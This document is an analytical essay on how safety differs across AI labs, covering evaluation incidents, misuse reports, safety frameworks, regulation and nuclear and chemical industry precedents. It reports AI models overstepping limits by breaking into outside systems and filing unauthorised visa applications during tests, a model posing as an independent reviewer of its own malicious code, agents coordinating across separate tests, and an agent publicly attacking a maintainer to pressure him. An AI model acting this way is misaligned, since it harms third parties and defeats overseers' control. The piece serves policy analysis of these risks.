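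The differences among Anthropic's own models are as large as any between companies. In Anthropic's simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The theoretical models give each lab one level of safety, but a lab's actual level can change a lot from one release to the next. Anthropic's checks before release had not revealed how bad Mythos 5 was in this respect, so even a lab that knows its own procedures well may not know how safe it is.

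These failures were partly shared because one contractor worked for all four developers. A shared failure affects several developers at once, but one repair can also fix it for all of them. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company began searching its records on July 23, after OpenAI's announcement on July 21, and found three incidents by the next day. Anthropic told Irregular on July 27. Google learned of its case at the end of July, according to The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026), so Anthropic's search probably helped uncover it.

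This is a best-shot effect in detection, because one developer's hard look alerted others to a danger in their own tests. If all four had looked with average effort, the fault might have lasted longer. Outside testers must now meet Anthropic's requirements before they run its unreleased models without filters, and any improvement that Irregular makes for one client could protect its other clients. A common rule would provide this protection more reliably. In a letter to Meta that August, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) called for federal standards on testing, containment and disclosure.

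### Where misusers go

People who want to do harm can look for the most capable model or the least guarded one. Developers' reports on misuse show that many choose a well-known model despite its safeguards. In November 2025 Anthropic said it had stopped a cyberattack that used Claude, and called it the first documented large-scale cyberattack run mostly by AI (Smith, 2025). Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, in seven areas that include hacking, fraud and biological misuse. Users in these cases worked with Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, and the stronger Fable and Mythos classes appeared only in a distillation case.

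This could mean that misusers don't need the strongest models, that tighter access and better filters kept them away, or that fewer people could use those models, and for less time. The cases show that models with safeguards still attract misuse, but not which safeguard had an effect.

Google's evidence is also mixed. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes attackers moving from early experiments with AI to using it on an industrial scale. In May the group found an attack on a previously unknown software flaw. Criminals had apparently developed the attack with AI and planned to use it against many targets, though Google doesn't think they used Gemini (Gülen, 2026, *Google detects AI-assisted cyber exploit before mass attack*). An alleged Chinese espionage group did try to build an automated hacking tool with Gemini, but never got it working, and Google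 shut down the accounts and other assets involved. According to SiliconANGLE, Google had not seen anybody use a fully autonomous attack system on real targets.

A company can report only the misuse it sees. Someone who downloads an open model and runs it privately leaves no record with any developer, so threat reports will overstate the share of misuse that happens on closed models. The reports also can't show where a blocked user goes next. The clearest sign that users move between providers comes from distillation, where the US agencies said that Chinese companies spread their requests over many providers. It is uncertain whether fraudsters and hackers do the same. Matching blocked accounts across companies would be one way to find out, and Anthropic says it shares intelligence with other companies in some cases.

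In an invented example, a closed model can complete a harmful task 50% of the time and its filters stop half of all attempts, so a misuser succeeds 25% of the time. An open model can complete the task 20% of the time but refuses only a tenth of attempts, so the misuser would succeed 18% of the time. The misuser therefore chooses the closed model. If its developer then improves the filters to stop 80% of attempts, the success rate there falls to 10% and the misuser switches to the open model. The developer would see the misuse disappear from its platform, but the misuser's chance of success would have fallen only from 25% to 18%.

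Tightening the closed model's filters further does not reduce the risk here. Any further reduction has to come from the open model or from defences outside both companies. If the open model became as capable as the closed one, the misuser would succeed 45% of the time, however good the closed model's filters were.

Capability hardly mattered in the Grok case. Around the start of 2026, users had Grok turn photographs of real people into sexualised images. Grok is built into the social network X, so they could make and publish the images in the same place. Many image generators are technically capable of this, so weak safeguards and easy access probably determined where it happened. Raising xAI's safeguards to the standard of its peers would have prevented a good deal of harm, even if the most determined users had gone elsewhere.

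Some harm can't easily be attributed to any one developer. OpenClaw is software that gives an AI agent broad permissions and tools for personal use. After a volunteer maintainer of a widely used software library rejected an OpenClaw agent's contribution, the agent published a personal attack on him to pressure him into changing his mind (Anthropic, 2026). The developer of the underlying model, the makers of OpenClaw and the person who set up the agent each controlled part of what the agent could do.

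### Flaws fixed for everybody

The strongest evidence that a capable and careful lab can protect others comes from software security. In April 2026 Anthropic judged its Mythos model too good at hacking for general release and gave it first to a small group of trusted organisations through Project Glasswing, including Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase. Mythos found thousands of software flaws. Once a software maker fixes one of them and its customers install the update, attackers cannot use that flaw against those customers, whichever developer's model the attackers have.

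How much this helps depends on whether models tend to find the same flaws. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, a leading model finds 60 of them, and a weaker model, available to anyone, later finds 30. If the leading model also found all of those 30, repairing its 60 removes them all. If the two models find flaws independently, about 12 of the 30 remain. Similar models are therefore useful for defence, although similar tests were a weakness when labs were looking for dangerous behaviour.

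OpenAI's accident had a similar benefit. Its agents exploited flaws in a commercial package software product with many other users. OpenAI reported the flaws to the maker, JFrog, and Willison notes that one update credited OpenAI's staff for eight of the flaws it listed. Some protection also came from outside the leading labs. Hugging Face used open-source models to investigate the break-in, and the software repository's security systems removed Mythos 5's malicious package after about an hour.

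The benefit also depends on the careful lab reaching the capability first and waiting long enough for repairs. If a careless lab had built an equivalent of Mythos first and released it to everyone, attackers and defenders would have gained access at the same time. A leader's head start can therefore reduce the harm done by other labs' models, a benefit that the race models mostly leave out. The leader's own model still adds to the risk, and a model in the Mythos family produced the most worrying of Anthropic's four incidents.

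### Why careful labs report more accidents

Capability is the most obvious reason for the pattern in the accidents. A weaker model that reached the internet by mistake might not manage to break into anything. OpenAI expects many other developers' models, including open ones, to reach similar capability soon. If accidents then start at companies that test and monitor less, the current record is a poor guide to which companies are dangerous.

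A developer that runs few hacking tests also has few chances for this sort of accident, but it knows less about what it is releasing. Anthropic's first search covered 141,006 test runs and found break-ins in six, or about four in every 100,000. These companies had their accidents while running tests, which the grading exercises reward.

The number of known incidents also depends on how thoroughly people search. Anthropic's first search missed a fourth incident, which came to light in August as the company gathered records for the evaluation organisation METR. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. In late September it discovered the visa applications and other unauthorised use of outside systems. OpenAI's count grew partly because outsiders searched. *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* (Nolan, 2026)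 reports one such investigation.

Finally, companies differ in what they disclose. Google kept its case private because its models had done no harm and had stopped by themselves. The public did not hear for months about the Medicare portal, where an agent had reached both public and non-public files (Coker (2026), in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*). Australia's prime minister said the disclosure took "way too long" (Kobie (2026), in *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*). Anthropic published its first three incidents within a week of finding them. In September it withdrew its early explanation that they were mostly operational failures and called the models' behaviour misaligned, which left its reputation in worse shape than if it had investigated less.

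Here is how these factors could combine, with invented figures for two labs.

| | Lab A | Lab B |
|---|---|---|
| Risky test runs | 100,000 | 10,000 |
| Break-ins per 100,000 runs | 5 | 50 |
| Actual break-ins | 5 | 5 |
| Share the lab detects | 90% | 20% |
| Share of those it discloses | 100% | 50% |
| Expected public reports | 4.5 | 0.5 |

The two labs cause the same number of break-ins, although Lab A appears nine times as dangerous and each of its runs is ten times safer. Aggregate risk depends on the number of break-ins, not the rate per run, so a careful lab that does ten times as much dangerous work can contribute as much risk as a careless one. A fair comparison therefore needs both the rate, to judge each lab's care, and the total, to judge its share of the danger.

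A developer's silence is also weak evidence of safety. If a lab has five break-ins and each has a 10% chance of becoming public, there is a 59% chance that nobody outside hears of any. Willison's list includes only cases involving the same four developers, but that doesn't show that xAI, Mistral and the Chinese companies have had none.

### What the record says about catastrophe

None of these accidents came close to the legal threshold for a catastrophe, but the lack of a catastrophe so far is only weak evidence of which labs are careful. If one lab has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year and another has a 12% chance, their chances of going three years without one are 97% and 68%. A clean three-year record is therefore only 1.4 times as likely at the safer lab. That ratio would take about 25 years to reach 20, and both companies would have changed greatly by then.

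Smaller incidents happen often enough to count, but they are informative about a disaster only if they share its causes. A break-in during a test is evidence about loss of control, because it shows what a model will do when containment fails. It is almost no help in judging whether the same lab would stop somebody from making a biological weapon. WDBO's *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI* reports that Anthropic blocked research that could have led to such weapons. That is evidence that people seek this kind of help and that a safeguard worked at least sometimes, but the attempts nobody noticed matter most.

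The details of incidents are often more useful than their number. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment and no coordination between agents in its four incidents. In the AISI test, however, Mythos 5 created a second account to pose as an independent reviewer of its malicious code, and defended the code after someone warned that it was malware. OpenAI's agents coordinated across tests that should have been separate. Four incidents were too few to show everything that one model would do, and an industry that learned only from its most open member would have missed the coordination.

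Better reporting would make the differences between labs easier to judge. On October 9, after Anthropic reported the visa applications, the White House said AI companies must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and repair the damage. Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026), in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*, note that the White House didn't explain how it would enforce this or what the penalties would be. Companies can also disclose only the incidents they know about, and the victims Anthropic managed to reach in July hadn't noticed the break-ins either.

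## How safety practices spread and how they are withdrawn

Other labs can reduce the risk they pose by copying a careful lab, or increase it by using a careless one as an excuse, and frontier developers have done both since 2023. Most of them now publish the kind of document that one company introduced, but the exceptions in those documents have spread more widely than the strongest promises.

### From one framework to thirteen

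Anthropic published the first safety framework on September 19, 2023, and OpenAI published its own that December. Google DeepMind followed on May 17, 2024, a few days before the Seoul summit, where sixteen companies promised to write one. Their deadline was the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, and Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published their first frameworks that month. By October 2025, GovAI had counted thirteen frameworks, including one from the Shanghai AI Laboratory.

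OpenAI acted five months before the Seoul promise, which suggests that it was imitating Anthropic or did not want to seem less careful than a rival. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon followed Anthropic more than sixteen months later, and only when a deadline arrived. So Anthropic's example seems to have influenced its closest competitor, while most of the others needed pressure from governments.

Under the Seoul commitments, summarised in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), companies promised to define the level at which a severe risk became intolerable, explain how they would stay below it, and not develop or deploy a model if they couldn't. But the commitments carried no penalty, and Mistral and Z.ai still had no framework two years later. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai signed a Chinese set of commitments that asks companies to define "realistic safety risk baselines",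 but these haven't led any of them to publish a framework.

Later frameworks were also weaker. Stelling and colleagues scored the first two companies to publish at 34% and 33%, and no later adopter above 24%. A deadline can make a company publish a framework, but it doesn't give the company a reason to make it strict.

### Safeguards against biological misuse

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with its stronger ASL-3 protections, although it hadn't yet established that the model was dangerous enough to need them. In July OpenAI took a similar precaution with ChatGPT agent, treating it as highly capable in biology without definite proof. OpenAI had committed in April, before Anthropic's release, to extra safeguards at that level of capability. Both companies had written down in advance what they would do, and their models were approaching the same danger at about the same time,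 which explains the two-month gap at least as well as imitation does.

By June 2026, five of the nine companies in the institute's index had published plans for biological misuse, but the plans varied widely in strength. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind tied specific safeguards to specific capability levels. Meta promised refusals and filters but disclosed no threshold for when a model becomes dangerous. xAI set a numerical limit on a test of restricted biology and chemistry questions but didn't specify which safeguards would follow if a model exceeded it.

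Biological filters probably spread easily because few paying customers want help with dangerous pathogens. A lab that blocks such requests loses little business and doesn't fall behind in capability. Slower releases and tighter internal security set a lab back much more, so the spread of biological filters is weak evidence that labs will copy those practices too.

The practice of labs testing each other's models has spread less. In August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic published the results of tests each had run on the other's public models. A rival's staff bring different methods, so they may catch what the company's own tests miss. GovAI also notes that such exchanges could help a company judge how capable and how well protected a competitor's model is. But they depend on consent, and a lab that expects to do badly has the least reason to take part.

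### Exceptions that follow the competition

A competitor-relative clause lets a company relax a safeguard if its rivals lack it. Anthropic's 2023 policy contained only a narrow version. In an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe, the company might loosen its restrictions after consulting the government. In October 2024 Anthropic broadened the clause to cover any developer that had passed or was about to pass one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards, and so posed a serious risk to the world.

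Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published frameworks with related provisions in February 2025, and OpenAI did so that April. Six companies therefore adopted the broader kind of exception within about six months, whereas the same six had taken almost seventeen months to adopt frameworks. The comparison is a little unfair, since three of them were writing their first frameworks at the time. Microsoft's and Amazon's wording is also vague, and may only mean that they compare a model with the tools people already have.

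The clauses differ in how far they let a company go.

| Framework | What the company may take into account | Limits on its use |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, April 2026 | How its capabilities and safeguards "compare to those of relevant competitors" | The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve if this plays a major role |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | A rival's highly capable model without comparable safeguards | OpenAI must confirm the facts, announce the change and stay more protective than the rival |
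| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Public models with similar capabilities and weaker security | None specified, since the security levels are only recommendations |
| Meta, April 2026 | Whether releasing the model could "uniquely enable" a catastrophe | Applies to only part of the definition of a critical risk |

OpenAI's clause is the most carefully drafted, although the company announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the whole framework. The clause requires that relaxing a safeguard "not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm". It also requires OpenAI to stay more protective than its rival, but that is easy if the rival does almost nothing.

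### Judging risk by what rivals already add

Anthropic and OpenAI defend these clauses by arguing that one company's precautions achieve little when an equally capable model is available without them. Anthropic argued in its 2025 policy that the extra risk from relaxing its safeguards would be "small". GovAI suspects that companies also want to save the time and money that safeguards take, though no company gives that reason in its framework.

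This defence depends on the weakest-link rule. In the earlier examples, the three labs had risks of 1%, 2% and 12%. If the two careful labs relax until each is at 11%, aggregate risk stays at 12% when only the worst lab counts. If the labs fail independently, it more than doubles, from 14.6% to 30.3%, even though the labs have become almost identical.

So the argument is strongest for misuse by well-informed people who can easily switch models. GovAI doubts that many misusers fit this description. Misusers may not know which model has the weakest safeguards, or may find an open model too hard to run, and would use a famous one instead. Some could also do more harm with two unguarded models than with either alone, if the models have different strengths.

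The defence hardly works for accidents. If a chatbot sometimes encourages suicide, a second chatbot with the same fault exposes more people to it. GovAI argues similarly that two models, each with a 1% chance of causing a disaster through loss of control, carry roughly double the risk of one, and that escaped models might also make one another more dangerous.

A company must also judge correctly how capable a rival's model is, how well the rival protects it, and how much total risk would rise if the company relaxed its own safeguards. Anthropic couldn't settle how capable its own Opus 4 was before releasing it, and it knows far less about other companies' models. Having more rivals also gives a company more chances to find an excuse for relaxing its safeguards. If a company has an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging each of five rivals to be less careful than itself, it has a 41% chance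 of making that mistake at least once.

GovAI describes two ways in which such clauses could erode safety. One is a race to the bottom, in which the other companies quickly drop to the standard of a single careless one. The other is a slower build-up of small relaxations. If six companies each relax a safeguard twice in a year, and each relaxation adds the maximum 5% their rules allow to the industry's total hazard, the increases compound to about 80%, even though every decision stayed within the limit. The Frontier Model Forum, the leading labs' own industry body, has warned of this kind of "risk creep".

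Comparison with others does not have to lower standards. Under a principle in European transport regulation, a new system must be at least as safe overall as the existing state of the art. AI companies' clauses instead use a less careful competitor as the baseline. GovAI finds it hard to imagine an airline persuading its regulator to accept weaker safety measures because another airline had killed more people.

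Courts might not accept the reasoning either. GovAI gives the example of a worker who gets a fatal disease after working at five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two would have been enough to cause the disease. Each mine could argue that the worker would have died anyway, but in some jurisdictions all of them would be liable. An AI company would have an even weaker defence if it had recognised a danger, guarded against it and then removed the safeguard because a competitor had none.

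On balance, the critics have the stronger case on accidents and loss of control, while the companies have a reasonable case on some kinds of misuse and theft. A clause that applied only to those kinds of misuse and theft, and only if an outsider confirmed that the rival's safeguards were weaker, would keep most of what is defensible in the present clauses.

### The promise to pause

In February 2026, version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy removed the company's commitment to pause. A reviewer for the Future of Life Institute describes the new position as a "consideration" of pausing that depends on what competitors do.

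Anthropic's stated reason is that a careful developer that stops alone falls behind, lets developers with weaker protections set the pace, and loses the chance to do safety research on the most advanced models. The leading-developer rule supports this argument if the lead would pass to someone much less careful. But if every lab's hazard counts toward aggregate risk, as in Gan's model, stopping alone still helps.

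The argument also leaves out how a firm promise affects competitors. In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, rivals slow down when one company can convince them that it will be cautious. If a company withdraws its best-known promise because keeping it would be burdensome, it will have more trouble convincing rivals next time, and other companies that make similar promises may too.

The institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or abandoned such pledges. Its reviewers blame Anthropic's retreat for undermining frameworks "across the board". The dates only partly support this. Google DeepMind and OpenAI added their competitor-relative provisions in February and April 2025, about a year before version 3.0, so version 3.0 can't have caused them. Anthropic's broader exception of October 2024 came before both and is a more plausible influence, though all three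 companies also faced the same commercial pressure.

The institute isn't a neutral observer. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* points out that it has long campaigned for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk, and that several of its reviewers share its concerns. One of them, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, accuses companies of planning to release systems even when this is demonstrably unsafe (Future of Life Institute). Anthropic's decision in November to hold back its newest model for six weeks doesn't fit that description well, but the length of the delay now depends on the company's judgement rather than on a promise it made beforehand.

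### Turning practice into rules

In September 2025, two years after Anthropic's first policy, California made safety frameworks mandatory for the largest developers. Several other rules and agreements call for wider adoption of practices that began at a few companies.

| | Whom it covers | What it asks for | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | Companies that sign | A framework, and no release if risk stays too high | Penalties, and companies that didn't sign |
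| EU Code of Practice, 2025 | Companies that sign | Measurable risk limits, safety margins, security goals, clear responsibilities | Non-signers, who must show in another way that they obey EU law |
| SB 53, 2025 | Developers above California's computing threshold, with most duties on those above $500 million in revenue | A published framework that the company follows, and reports on its tests | Any minimum level of strictness |
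| White House accord, 2026 | Six American companies | Internal controls, internal checks, outside audits, board oversight | Legal force, limits on speed, all other developers |

SB 53 requires a large developer to publish how it sets danger thresholds, reduces risks and decides whether to release a model or use it extensively inside the company, and then to follow what it has published. But each company chooses its own thresholds, so two labs can both obey the law while one takes far more risk. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company subject to all of the law's duties.

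A law of this kind can discourage ambitious promises, since a company that publishes a strict rule may break the law if it later fails to follow it. Anthropic now has a Frontier Compliance Framework alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy. The framework defines catastrophe much as the law does and mainly covers models that outsiders can use. The company's plans for more extreme dangers are in the Responsible Scaling Policy. This division keeps Anthropic's most demanding aims out of the document it wrote for regulators, though the reason may just be tidy drafting.

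New York and Illinois have passed laws that closely resemble California's. Illinois also requires independent audits, which almost no company had in June 2026. Safety requirements have become stricter as they spread between legislatures, whereas frameworks became less strict as they spread between companies.

The European code's requirements go further than SB 53's. Companies that sign must set measurable limits on each severe risk, leave a margin for error, specify which kinds of thief their security should stop, and give the people responsible enough staff and computing power. Signing is voluntary, but the code helps companies comply with the EU's AI Act, which binds anyone who offers a sufficiently powerful general-purpose model in the EU. When the code opened for signature in 2025, Meta refused and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Mistral, Europe's leading developer,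 signed the code but came last in the institute's index a year later. So far the code has not made Mistral visibly more careful, although regulators may see documents that the public doesn't.

The White House accord covers both Meta and xAI. According to Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), each company must monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, and make sure they don't break into other systems. An internal team and an independent outsider must each assess whether these controls work, and a committee of independent directors must receive the results and see that the company fixes any problems.

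If the companies did all this, the change would be greatest at xAI, which had no audit or oversight body in June 2026, and at Meta, whose board had no power over releases. The outside audits would be new even to the leaders. The accord's terms on these points go beyond current practice at any of the six companies, and following them would narrow the differences between the companies by raising standards.

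Nothing compels the companies to do it, however. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, notes that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements. The text also doesn't specify how good the controls must be, so an auditor could confirm that a weak control was working as the company intended. Amodei called the accord only "a start", according to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, while the presidential adviser David Sacks treated it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility. Both views are consistent with the companies' statement that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

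Some follow-up has begun. Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*, report that a body called the Super Intelligence Force first met in October. It commissioned a study of the risks in cybersecurity, biosecurity and control of models, and asked the official Emil Michael to set up incident reporting. If that reporting extends to every signatory, companies would find it harder to look safe by keeping quiet about incidents.

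Companies can also weaken a rule before it takes effect. A draft executive order in May 2026 would have given the US government 90 days to review powerful models before release. According to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*, Trump put off signing it after objections from the industry and from Sacks, and the version he signed allows 30 days. The shorter period applies to all companies, so it lowers the minimum standard without changing the differences between them.

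### Proposals to slow down together

The companies that withdrew their own promises to pause have become more willing to discuss a joint pause. In June 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each endorsed having the option to slow or pause frontier development, and the head of Google DeepMind has also expressed support. The Future of Life Institute points out that they attached many conditions. Several well-funded companies in several countries, including the United States and China, would have to stop at the same time, on identical terms that others could verify. No company offered to go first, and the proposals did not specify what would trigger a pause, what would end it or who would decide.

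Those conditions make sense for a company that fears losing its lead, but together they give every participant a veto. If five developers each have an 80% chance of agreeing to a set of terms and decide independently, all five will agree only 33% of the time. If the agreement needed only four of them, it would take effect 74% of the time, but a fifth that stayed out could use the pause to catch up.

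Basu describes Amodei as the industry's most prominent advocate of slowing down. The White House summit in September followed suggestions from technology executives that frontier development should slow, according to Webindia123, but the accord they signed there contains no provision for slowing it.

Short of a full pause, labs could agree on a series of capability limits and require adequate safeguards before anyone passed each one. They would need a way to measure capability, and a simple measure could mislead them. Perplexity, for example, measures how uncertain a model is when predicting the next piece of text, so lower is better. But a lab can make a model much better at hacking or research through reinforcement learning, in which the model learns by trial and error on tasks, without making it better at predicting text. A limit based on perplexity could therefore leave labs racing to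 improve their models through reinforcement learning.

A shared limit would change which differences between labs matter, because it would hold back the leaders first and give the others time to catch up. The leading labs now have the best safety grades, which lowers risk if the leader determines the outcome. If nine labs reached the same limit together, that advantage would disappear, and the risk of passing the limit would depend on the average lab or the worst one. The safeguards required at each limit would then matter more than the limit itself, and every lab would have to meet them.

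Antitrust law is another obstacle. American law forbids competitors to make agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and a pact to hold back better products could easily look like one. A safety motive may not be a sufficient defense, since in 1978 the Supreme Court rejected a society of engineers' argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected public safety. Labs take much less legal risk by sharing test methods or incident reports than by agreeing on release dates in order to slow down.

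A statute would avoid most of this antitrust problem, because the companies would be obeying a law rather than an agreement among themselves. The accord's signatories have agreed to meet regularly and update their safety standards, but a voluntary document can't exempt them from antitrust law. A statute would still bind only the developers within its jurisdiction, and several of the companies with the lowest safety grades are Chinese.

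### Is the gap closing?

The Future of Life Institute has published four editions of its AI Safety Index since December 2024. Grades in the first ranged from a C for Anthropic to an F for Meta, with a D+ for OpenAI and Google DeepMind and a D- for xAI, according to UNU's *AI Safety Alert*. The next three all cover the same seven companies, along with a few others. The scores below come from the institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2025* (2025), its *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025) and its summary of the latest edition.

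| Company | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.64 | 2.67 | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | 2.10 | 2.31 | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.76 | 2.08 | 2.01 |
| Meta | 1.06 | 1.10 | 1.32 |
| xAI | 1.23 | 1.17 | 0.65 |
| Z.ai | 0.62 | 1.12 | 0.88 |
| DeepSeek | 0.37 | 1.02 | 0.47 |
| Average of the top three | 2.17 | 2.35 | 2.32 |
| Average of the other four | 0.82 | 1.10 | 0.83 |
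| Gap | 1.35 | 1.25 | 1.49 |

Over the year, the overall scores of the top three companies rose by 0.15 points and those of the other four barely changed, so the gap grew slightly. The gap had narrowed in the December edition, although Cumming (2025), in *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*, announced that edition for the institute as evidence of a "growing divide". Cumming was referring to risk assessment, safety frameworks and information sharing.

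The other two companies in the top three have been catching up with Anthropic. Google DeepMind was 0.88 points behind in July 2025 and 0.65 behind a year later. Meta's progress, which included a more detailed framework and tests it hadn't run before, is the best sign that a weaker company can improve, though xAI got worse. If careful labs lead others to improve, they seem to do so mainly among companies that already take part in the same discussions and face the same regulators.

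None of these changes is large enough to be sure of. The index had 33 indicators in July 2025, 35 that December and 37 in July 2026, when the institute added major safety incidents and military use. The review panel also changed, from six people to eight and then seven. DeepSeek's score nearly tripled in five months and then fell by more than half, which is hard to explain by changes in how the company works. A 0.14-point difference in the gap is small compared with those swings.

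Some of the movement may also reflect companies' willingness to answer questions. Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, told Axios that the index is already influencing discussions inside companies, and noted that more than half of them now complete its survey. But five companies completed it in each of the last two editions, while the number graded rose from eight to nine. Mistral, the newcomer, objects that the index penalises open models, whose users can build in the controls they need. That is a fair point about well-intentioned businesses, but someone planning misuse can leave the controls out.

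The scores also poorly reflect weakened commitments. Anthropic's grade for safety frameworks rose from a C+ in December 2025 (Future of Life Institute) to a B- in July 2026, even though the company had dropped its promise to pause between the two grades and the reviewers strongly objected. Its framework had become more detailed, and it had added outside reviews of its risk reports. The four leading American developers have become more alike on pausing because they all promise less than before, but comparing their scores would not show this.

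## What mixed safety standards did in other hazardous industries

AI companies have published safety frameworks for only about three years, but in nuclear power, chemicals and aviation, careful and careless companies have operated side by side for decades. In some cases there is data on what happened to the worst ones. American nuclear plants with poor records largely caught up with the rest. Chemical companies that signed a safety code cut their pollution no faster than companies that didn't. In banking, similarity was the danger, because banks that had spread their risks in the same way could fail together.

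### Hostages of each other

In March 1979 a reactor core partly melted at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. Nobody died, but the accident kept the American nuclear industry from expanding for more than three decades, according to the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, which studied other dangerous industries after the 2010 spill. Utilities with no connection to the plant suffered too. In *Hostages of Each Other*, Rees describes how the operators responded by policing themselves, with surprising success. The operators were in the same position as the labs in Gan's model, where a catastrophe at any one lab ruins them all.

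Nine months after the accident, the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), and by the end of 1980 every American company running or building a nuclear plant had joined. INPO inspected each site every two years. At the time of the oil spill, a team had about 20 members. A third were permanent inspectors, a third were on loan from utilities for 18 to 24 months, and the rest came from other companies' plants for that one inspection. The team spent two weeks preparing, two weeks at the site and a week or two writing the report. The borrowed inspectors took what they had learned back to their own plants.

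Once a year, INPO's president gathered the utilities' chief executives in a private room and showed them every site's grade, from 1 (best) to 5. About 40% of sites got a 1, and 10 to 15% got a 3 or 4. A chief executive whose site got a 4 had to explain it at the meeting. A 5 meant a shutdown, and INPO had not given a 5 since the late 1980s. Companies with good plants also lent staff to companies with bad plants, much like the direct help in Vicary and Sandler's weakest-link model.

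Embarrassment was not always enough. From December 1984, INPO's inspectors reported serious problems at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, where some employees were sleeping on the job. INPO followed up with more letters and visits, but the plant's response remained inadequate. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the government regulator, finally ordered the plant to shut down. INPO then condemned the owner's plan for restarting it, and several top executives lost their jobs in 1988. Dealing with this one company took more than three years and a government order, though the National Commission thinks the episode made the rest of the industry take INPO seriously.

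Insurance gave the utilities two more reasons to cooperate. The industry's mutual insurer, which covers damage to the plants, charged less for sites with top grades and would probably have dropped any company that left INPO. The NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* describes a separate scheme for damage to the public. Each site carries $500 million of liability insurance. If an accident costs more than that, every operator in the country must contribute up to about $166 million for each of its reactors. A company with ten reactors could therefore owe nearly $1.7 billion for an accident at another company's plant.

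With 95 reactors in the scheme, about $16.3 billion is available for any one accident. That is also the limit on liability, so the operators share large losses only up to that amount.

### What happened to the worst plants

In the early 1980s a typical American nuclear plant had six automatic emergency shutdowns a year, according to INPO's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007). By 2007 most had none. The NRC's *Fact Sheet on Plant Safety Performance After the TMI-2 Accident* reports that events with serious safety implications fell from almost 2.5 per plant in 1985 to 0.1 in 2007.

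These averages don't show whether the weak plants caught up. *Learning by Accident?* (David, Maude-Griffin and Rothwell, 1996) followed 47 plants from 1976 to 1991 and estimated each one's hazard of an unplanned outage. Most such outages begin with an emergency shutdown, which strains the equipment and gives other safety systems a chance to fail. After Three Mile Island, the hazard fell mainly at plants where it had been high. Most plants with a moderate or low hazard showed no significant change.

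Luck is unlikely to explain much of that pattern. A plant that had a few bad years by chance would tend to look better afterwards, but the plants averaged about 42 separate periods of operation each before 1980, which leaves less room for chance. This is good evidence that an industry can reduce risk by improving its worst performers while the best stay roughly where they are.

It is harder to say how much of the improvement INPO caused. Every plant belonged to INPO and answered to the NRC, so there is no comparison group. After the accident the NRC also required better control rooms and more training, and it eventually stationed at least two inspectors at each site. David and colleagues found that most of the improvement came after 1985. In the late 1980s the NRC kept several plants closed for years, and INPO won its dispute over Peach Bottom. That timing suggests that inspection worked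 best when backed by a credible threat, though the new training may also have taken years to show results.

The NRC's own ratings suggest that the gap has continued to narrow. In its March 2012 assessment, the NRC (2012) placed 11 reactors in its second performance category and four lower. For 2025, NucNet reports 90 of 95 reactors in the top category, five in the second and none below. The year before, 85 of 94 were in the top category, according to Nuclear News' *2025 annual assessments out for U.S. reactors* (2026). Part of the change since 2012 comes from permanent closures, including those of Crystal River 3 and Pilgrim, which were both in the second category then.

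INPO did not prevent every lapse. In 2002 the operators of the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered severe corrosion in the lid of the reactor vessel. INPO blamed this partly on a poor safety culture. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2019), a group critical of the industry, reviewed 14 special inspections that the NRC launched in 2010 and found that plant owners, and often the NRC itself, had tolerated known problems. Critics also question whether INPO can judge the utilities impartially when they fund it.

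### A chemical safety code without penalties

The chemical industry had the same kind of shared reputation. In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, and polls in the following years found that most Americans didn't distinguish one chemical company from another. In 1989 the main American trade association adopted a code called Responsible Care and made it a condition of membership. The code listed more than 100 management practices but let each company choose its own targets. A company could meet the waste-reduction requirement by using less office paper. Members assessed their own progress, and in the programme's first decade the association expelled nobody for falling short.

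In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, King and Lenox compared members with non-members using data on about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. American law required plants to report their toxic releases, so King and Lenox didn't have to rely on what companies chose to publish. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, then compared each plant's emissions with the level predicted from its size and type of business.

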